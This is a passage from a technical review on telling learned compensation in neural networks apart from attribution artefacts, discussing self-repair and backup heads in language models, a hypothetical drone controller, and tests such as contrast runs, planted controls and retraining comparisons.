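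The choice of parts limits the result more seriously. Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose output weights make words such as "true", "false" or "wrong" more or less likely. They fixed the list before running any doses, so the selection did not depend on how the parts responded. But parts that affect these words may behave differently from the rest of a model, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to this selection. The main experiment also covers only one task, with a one-word answer.

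### What an ordinary ablation does to the dose

The dose scale may explain some of the noise in earlier studies. If the core neuron has activity 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, its activity is 2 + λ, with λ = 1 for the true statement and λ = −1 for the false one. Setting the activity to zero for the true statement changes λ from 1 to −2. The researcher meant to remove the signal but has reversed it and made it twice as strong.

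Replacing the activity with an average of 2 gives λ = 0, as intended. But for another pair, with activities of 2.6 and 2.4, the midpoint is 2.5 and each unit of dose is only 0.1, so the same average gives λ = −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in size when they used this method. Using the activity from a randomly chosen statement is like tossing a coin, since it gives roughly λ = 1 (no change) if the statement has the same truth value and λ = −1 (a full swap) if it doesn't.

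A counterweight with a constant slope will therefore seem to repair a lot in some cases and nothing in others. This may partly explain what Rushing and Nanda saw, but nobody has shown that it does. Their experiments used ordinary text, where a word has no matched partner that could be used to define a dose.

### Are backup heads different?

Backup heads seem the best candidates for parts that switch on, so Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small. They used two of the three name movers as the core and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. These included five of the seven backup heads in the group. The head that McDougall and colleagues had explained had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the size of the next.

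An eighth head had a curved response at first. It depended on the core mainly through the strongest head, and its response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled both the core and that head. The remaining two heads, both backup heads, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads differently, as dormant parts that become important only when the name movers are removed. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part while the model is intact. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

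They also showed that the backup heads produce the repair. When they removed the name movers but held the eight known backups at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, so normalisation was not the main cause of that growth. But neither test shows that the heads switched on. In the first row of the three-way table above, holding the second part at −0.7 after removing the main part would also undo the repair.

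Two results from Gong and colleagues fit a proportional response better than a switch. The backup heads' contribution grew as they removed more of the name movers, and it was already 0.57 before they removed any, so the backups as a group were not dormant. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The backup heads also copied names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the input that the name movers normally receive. They suggest that several heads can do this job, and that the first to do it also removes the signal that would make later ones do it.

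On this account, the backup heads resemble the last row of the three-way table, where the second part supports the answer and the main signal reduces that support. The law of Ahmad and colleagues allows for this, because a negative slope means only that the core's signal lowers a part's contribution. One of their counterweights in Mistral has an "own" value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it adds about 0.22 to the margin in the normal model. Calling such a part an opponent is misleading, because it helps the right answer even when nothing has been ablated.

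The evidence so far favours a compensating response that is always present over one that switches on after an ablation, but it is stronger for heads and neurons that cancel a signal than for backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover in place, so their experiment would have missed a head that responds only when all three are removed. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a part that barely responds in the normal model but switches on after an ablation.

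### Opposition between neighbouring layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that parts of language models oppose each other in normal operation. The researchers compared what successive layers add to the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (the same direction). In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers often scored around −0.2, meaning that a layer partly reversed what the one before it had added. With lists of 4,096 numbers, unrelated outputs would almost never score that far from zero. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

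This opposition is learned. In one model with published intermediate versions, it was absent after 5% of training and visible by 21%. Ahmad and colleagues also found their counterweights in versions of the four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Such opposition is a mechanism nobody designed, even where it does not compensate for any loss.

But the study of neighbouring layers supports the law only indirectly. It describes opposition mostly between one layer and the next, while the counterweights in the true-or-false task are often five or ten layers after the core. This opposition was also absent in the GPT-2 models, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

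### Does the model react to damage?

Self-repair can substantially affect the output. In the Gemma model, fully swapping the core lowered the margin for true statements from about 4.4 to 1.55. Also replacing the activity of a single counterweight neuron lowered it to 1.08, so that neuron had been offsetting about 17% of the loss.

The counterweights also respond to a full swap, which only gives the core an activity it normally has on another statement, so it is still misleading to say that the model reacts to damage. If damage in general triggered the response, its source shouldn't matter much. Gong and colleagues tested this with sets of three other heads whose removal harmed the name task about as much as removing the name movers. With these sets, their method ranked the known backups no better than chance, which suggests that the backups respond to the name movers' signal in particular.

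The same distinction matters for a controller. Suppose part of a drone's network always subtracts 70% of the camera's contribution to the steering command. If the camera signal disappears, the command changes by only 30% of the camera's direct effect, even though the drone has no substitute for the camera. An engineer might mistakenly conclude that another part has taken over.

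## Which tests separate learned compensation from artefact?

Most claims about compensation can be tested without further attributions, because anyone with a copy of the trained model can run it on inputs of their choice. The easiest tests need only such runs. Others need new training or access to the model's internals, and they address explanations that the easiest tests do not rule out.

### How often do researchers test what attributions suggest?

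Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the use of saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents trained to play video games. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's output. The authors found 46 such claims in 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed. Only three claims (7%) came with a further experiment, and one of those experiments only produced more saliency maps.

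Atrey and colleagues then tested three readings. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a gap in the wall lets the ball through to the far side. Saliency maps highlight the gap, which many people took to mean that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when the wall is shifted sideways. Instead, it grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. The map was therefore poor evidence of aiming, though the agent may still aim at gaps, since the test measured the highlight and not where the ball went.

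In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Altering the displayed score in four ways changed how well the agent did, mostly because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The third reading was that enemies become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, which would have cast doubt on this reading before any experiment. When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were close to zero.

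It is hard to tell how much practice has improved since. *Position* (2026), a call for sounder foundations in explainability research, cites a 2023 finding that one in three papers evaluates its explanations only with anecdotes. That figure covers all kinds of explanations, so it can't be compared with the 7%. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for an analysis of how researchers use saliency maps.

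Some studies are much better. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. About 60% of the attribution went to the bricks with two algorithms, and about 20% with the other two. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the agents with the 60% share lost nearly all their reward and the others lost almost none. Changing a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display affected none of the agents. Three other attribution methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

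### State the prediction first

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form that states which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour that representation produces. This makes it easier to see whether any result could contradict the claim. One claim in their survey was that an agent mistook a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this.

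For the drone, one testable prediction is that a given change in the motion signal will move the steering command more when the image is blurred than when it is sharp. Before the test, the engineer should choose the type of blur, the scale of the output and the smallest difference that would count. The test should also use flights that were not used to find the pattern. Otherwise, the engineer can easily keep trying analyses until one shows the pattern by chance. If there are ten independent ways to summarise the scores, and each has a 5% chance of showing the pattern by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

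### The contrast test

The most useful single test subtracts the effect of input $b$ when input $a$ is healthy from its effect when $a$ has failed:

$$C=\bigl[f(a_{\text{failed}},b_1)-f(a_{\text{failed}},b_0)\bigr]-\bigl[f(a_{\text{healthy}},b_1)-f(a_{\text{healthy}},b_0)\bigr]$$

This takes four runs of the model per case. The table applies it to the switching, averaging and saturating models from earlier sections. In the first two, $a$ reads 4 when healthy and 0 after it fails, and $b$ moves from 0 to 4. In the saturating model, each input adds 3 to the log-odds when present.

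| Model | Effect of $b$, $a$ healthy | Effect of $b$, $a$ failed | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a health flag | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| Average of $a$ and $b$ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 |
| Saturating model, in probability | 0.998 − 0.953 = 0.045 | 0.953 − 0.500 = 0.453 | 0.408 |
| Saturating model, in log-odds | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 |

The contrast separates switching from plain redundancy, which SHAP scores alone often fail to distinguish. It also avoids the problems with shares, sampling error and credit for ignored inputs, because it doesn't use attributions. The same four outputs, with the sign reversed, form the building block of a SHAP interaction value. But here the engineer chooses the failure and the change in $b$, whereas SHAP takes them from the background data.

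A healthy $a$ of 4 and a $b$ of 0 contradict each other, and a model may treat the contradiction as a failure of $b$. Changing $b$ by no more than the normal disagreement between the sensors avoids this problem. The engineer should also look at the contrasts for individual cases, since positive and negative contrasts can cancel in an average.

The contrast cannot detect suppression. In the model $x_1-x_2$, raising $x_2$ by 4 always lowers the output by 4, so the contrast is zero even though the model cancels noise. A better test for suppression is to raise the noise in both sensors while keeping the signal fixed. If the model cancels the noise, its output will stay the same in this test but change when the noise rises in only one sensor. This test needs a simulator or a recording in which the noise is known.

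### Other scales and other versions of SHAP

The saturating model shows why the scale matters. Its contrast of 0.408 comes only from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of changing social networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" and one that is already present before the conversion "conceptual".

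The problem also arises with outcomes other than probabilities. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two inputs and some noise. Regressing the outcome itself on the inputs gives a significant interaction between them, but regressing its logarithm gives almost none (−0.018, p = 0.57).

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a classifier's final decision is another possible output. Suppose a system acts whenever the saturating model's probability exceeds 0.9. With $a$ present, it acts whether or not $b$ is present, but without $a$ it acts only if $b$ is present. The same model therefore has a contrast of 1 on the decision scale, 0.408 in probability and 0 in log-odds.

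Some contrasts do not depend on this choice of scale. Suppose $b$ has no effect while $a$ is healthy but a clear effect after $a$ fails. No strictly increasing change of scale can remove that difference, because it preserves whether two outputs are equal. Nor can it remove a change in an effect's sign. A contrast between a small effect and a large one is weaker evidence, since a curved scale may produce it.

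If the claim rests on SHAP scores, the engineer should also recompute them with healthy flights and then failed flights as the background, using both interventional and conditional SHAP. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, which would at least let others repeat the calculation. A pattern that disappears under another setting may still be real. For example, the flag-based switch's scores change with the background, but its contrast stays at 4.

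### Realistic failures, by kind and by degree

A positive contrast applies only to the kind of failure tested. The table gives the contrasts for four models when sensor $a$ drops to 0 and when it sticks at 7.

| Model | $a$ drops to 0 | $a$ sticks at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with a health flag | 4 | 4 |
| Returns $b$ only if $a$ is exactly 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Returns the larger reading | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

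The model that returns the larger reading has a backup when one reading drops to 0, but not when one is falsely high. An engineer who tested only the drop to 0 might trust the model far too much.

The failure should also look realistic. Atrey and colleagues criticise saliency maps because most of them come from blurring or masking pixels, which produces screens the game would never show. They instead changed the state of the game and let it draw the new screen. For the drone, this means adding fog to the simulator instead of painting over the image. They also warn against changes that alter too much at once. If the engineer degrades the camera by flying in heavy rain, the steering may change because the rain also affects how the drone handles.

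Varying the severity of the failure gives a more demanding test, because theory sometimes predicts the whole curve. Suppose both sensors are right on average, their errors are independent and the controller has no other information. The most accurate weighted average then gives $b$ a weight of

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2},$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the errors. As the variance of the camera's error rises from a quarter of the motion sensor's to four times as much, the weight on the motion sensor should rise from 0.2 to 0.8. A flat line would suggest redundancy, and a sudden jump would suggest a switch.

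A graded test also needs a comparison with parts or inputs that should not respond. When Gong and colleagues reduced the output of GPT-2 Small's name movers in four equal steps, the output of the backup heads grew by a similar amount each time, to 15% above normal. Output from matched random heads grew by only 0.6%, so the response was not a general rise across the network. However, Ahmad and colleagues showed in their graded-dose study that a smooth response can come from a part that always opposes the main signal.

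### Repeated training

The contrast test can show whether one controller compensates. Showing that this kind of training produces compensation requires several runs with different random seeds. A few may not be enough, because if one run in five produces a switch, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten runs will produce none.

Agreement between runs doesn't rule out a fault in the data they share. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, used SHAP on models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The importance rankings were almost identical across seeds, samples of students and two versions of SHAP, with correlations of 0.989 to 1.000. But one of the two datasets had originally contained many duplicate rows, so a student's recent accuracy sometimes included the answer the model had to predict. Removing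 the duplicates changed the ranking. Checking how well each input predicted the answer by itself revealed the problem, which running more seeds would not have done.

### Control models

If a controller learned to compensate by training on failures, an otherwise identical controller trained without failures should have a much smaller contrast. If the two contrasts are similar, the response must come from something else, such as the structure of the network or ordinary training. The response would still be an undesigned mechanism, but training on failures would not have produced it. Self-repair appears even in language models that never lost a part during training, so compensation alone doesn't show that a controller learned it from failures.

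A stricter control includes the failures but removes the benefit of responding to them. For instance, the engineer could make the camera fail just as often but replace the motion signal with random readings during each failure. Relying more on the motion sensor during a failure would then increase the error. If the contrast remains, something other than its usefulness to the controller must have produced it.

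Selder and colleagues used a control of this kind with a simulated human arm that presses one of four coloured buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on the sense of the arm's own position than on vision, perhaps because they had learned where the buttons were. The researchers therefore trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. The sight of the buttons received significantly more attribution in these agents. But they also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in how much they needed vision. A more direct test would move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and check whether they press the old positions.

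*ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without simulated gaps in their inputs. One task was to detect prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan (T2w, ADC and DWI). The table gives the probability that a model ranks a patient with cancer above one without and, in brackets, the change from the result with all three scans.

| Scans available | Standard training | Random removal at a fixed rate | Removal rate adapted to each scan's importance |
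|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| DWI only | 0.773 (−0.058) | 0.818 (−0.022) | 0.842 (−0.045) |
| ADC only | 0.732 (−0.099) | 0.738 (−0.102) | 0.739 (−0.148) |
| T2w only | 0.656 (−0.175) | 0.685 (−0.155) | 0.663 (−0.224) |

Nizam and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method makes models more robust to missing scans, and with a single scan it is more accurate than standard training. But its advantage is larger with all three scans than with any single scan except DWI. When only ADC or T2w remains, its accuracy falls more than the standard model's. These results fit a generally better model at least as well as one that compensates for missing scans. They also varied considerably between the five rounds of cross-validation, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

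### Planted controls

A negative result means little unless the test could have found compensation. The engineer can check this by running the whole analysis on a controller built with a known switch. Mixing the switch with an averaging model shows how small an effect the analysis can detect. If the switch supplies a fraction $w$ of the output and the averaging model supplies the rest, the contrast is $4w$. An analysis that detects the switch at $w=0.5$ but not at $w=0.1$ cannot rule out weak compensation.

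Negative controls, such as the plain averaging model or a dummy sensor that produces random readings, show how often the analysis finds compensation that isn't there. If the dummy seems to take over from the camera as often as the motion sensor does, the pattern isn't evidence of learned compensation.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) provide a more elaborate system for such tests, a software copy of the Atari 2600 games console on which gradient-based attribution methods can run. Every step of the machine is known, and the copy matches a reference emulator exactly in 64 games. They were partly responding to a 2017 study that applied standard neuroscience methods to a similar microprocessor and found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip works. So far, Maier and colleagues have checked attributions only informally, along the path from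 joystick to screen. The console is also a designed program, so a method that works on it could still fail on a trained network, whose mechanisms may be less tidy.

### Why retraining without an input tests something else

A common way to check an input's importance is to remove it, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. This tests how accurate a model can be with the remaining inputs, not what the original model does. Suppose sensor $b$ is as good as sensor $a$ and the true value is 4. The table compares what happens when $a$ fails in three trained models with what happens when a model is retrained without $a$.

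| Original model | Its output after $a$ drops to 0 | Output of a new model trained without $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only $a$ | 0 | 4 |
| Averages $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 4 |
| Switches to $b$ | 4 | 4 |

The last column has the same entry in every row because the new model learns from the data and keeps nothing from the old one, as with the retrained prey of Mi and colleagues. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* therefore uses retraining to measure how informative the inputs are and SHAP to describe the trained network.

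In *TopoSHAP*, Papillon and Miolane (2026) measured how far the two approaches can diverge. They studied neural networks for data such as molecules, in which atoms, bonds and rings exchange information along several routes. Each route has its own module, and they used Shapley values to divide the network's performance among six of these modules. In one version, they trained a network briefly and switched off modules in it. In the other, they trained a separate network for each of the 64 combinations of modules. They did this for 12 combinations of dataset and settings with three seeds each, for a total of 2,304 networks.

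The two sets of Shapley values had a correlation of only 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.52), and correlations for individual settings ranged from −0.37 to 0.94. Papillon and Miolane warn against concluding from a fixed model's attributions that a retrained model would need the same parts, since a network may rely on one of two equally useful routes.

Not all of the disagreement comes from that difference, though. The masked networks had trained for only five passes through the data, and the two versions used different test data and different measures of performance. Using accuracy for both where possible raised the correlation to 0.32. In some settings the result also varied widely between seeds. The experiment removed modules, so the 0.23 correlation may not apply to removing inputs.

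Padi and colleagues explain that setting an input to zero in a trained model can create an off-manifold input, so the result mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of an unfamiliar case. Retraining without the input avoids this problem, but it replaces the model being studied. To study compensation, it is better to test the original model on a realistic failure of the input.

Retraining can also expose faults in the data. At one stage, Padi and colleagues calculated a skill's difficulty in a way that accidentally revealed the correct answer in the training data. This input then received 36% of the total SHAP importance, while accuracy on new students fell. The removal test failed until they fixed the error, after which removing the inputs that SHAP ranked highest did more harm than removing random ones. Two simpler importance rankings did about as well as SHAP, so passing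 this test doesn't show that SHAP is better than they are.

### The route inside the model

The tests so far concern the controller's behaviour, but a claim that it detects blur and turns down the image signal is about its internal workings. To test that claim, the engineer looks for units whose activity follows the amount of blur, then overwrites that activity. If the claim is right, giving these units their blurred-flight activity during a clear flight should increase the effect of the motion signal, and giving them their clear-flight activity during a blurred flight should reduce it. Using activity from matched flights avoids the extreme changes that can result from setting units to zero.

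A prediction made from the weights before any intervention is even stronger evidence. Ahmad and colleagues found that a statistic computed only from a language model's weights predicted which parts would respond most strongly to a change in the core. But a successful intervention shows only that one route contributes, and other routes can remain. For example, the edited CoinRun network could still avoid most saws after losing its saw feature.

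### Does the response help?

A controller can respond to a failure without offsetting it, so the test is to block the response and measure how much the error grows. In the flag-based switch, forcing the flag to stay at 1 after $a$ drops to 0 gives an output of 0, when the true value is 4. When the flag is free to change, the switch returns 4, so the response removes the whole error. The test has to measure error because a steady output is not enough to show compensation; a controller that ignored every sensor would also have one.

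Retraining the controller without the camera helps show how much compensation was possible. Suppose that after the camera fails, the drone's average position error is 5 metres if the engineer blocks the response and 2.6 metres if not, while a controller trained without a camera averages 2 metres. The response then removes 2.4 of the 3 metres that the other sensors could plausibly recover, or 80%. If blocking the response makes no difference, then probably either the change in the controller is a side effect, as van Zijl suspected of the steeper rudder slopes, or the vehicle's natural stability is compensating for the failure.

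### Choosing between the tests

Writing down the prediction needs no computation. The contrast test, graded failures and changes of output scale need only runs of the existing model, and a small controller can complete thousands of runs quickly. Recomputing SHAP takes more compute but no training. Each additional seed or control model means training another model, which is feasible for a drone controller but usually not for a large language model. Tracing the internal route takes the most skilled work, so it makes sense to leave it until the behaviour is certain. If the contrast is zero for realistic failures and the same analysis finds a planted switch, there is little reason to keep looking for switching.

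The table matches common patterns with the test most likely to decide between their explanations.

| Observed pattern | Rival explanations | Deciding test | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$'s share of the attribution rises when $a$ fails | $a$'s score shrank and $b$'s did not change | Contrast test | Why the effect of $b$ changes, if it does |
| $b$'s own score rises when $a$ fails | A larger reading, a curved output scale or a different reference | Contrast test with a fixed change in $b$, repeated in log-odds | Whether training on failures caused it |
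| One score falls as another rises | Selected cases, a fixed total or sampling error | Plot all cases and repeat the calculation; for suppression, raise the noise in both sensors | Whether the second sensor has other uses |
| An apparent backup sensor receives credit | Correlation with the failed sensor | Change the backup alone during a failure | Other kinds of failure |
| The contrast is positive | Network structure or ordinary training | Control models trained without failures | The internal route |
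| The pattern appears in one trained model | A chance result of training | Repeat with new seeds | Faults in the shared data |
| Output hardly changes after the loss of a part | Redundancy or constant cancellation | Weaken the part by degrees and compare with the intact model | Responses to the loss of several parts |
| A model retrained without $a$ is just as accurate | Other inputs carry the same information | Make $a$ fail in the original model | How the original model copes |
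| Performance holds up after a failure | Natural stability or redundancy | Block the response and measure performance | Failures outside the test |
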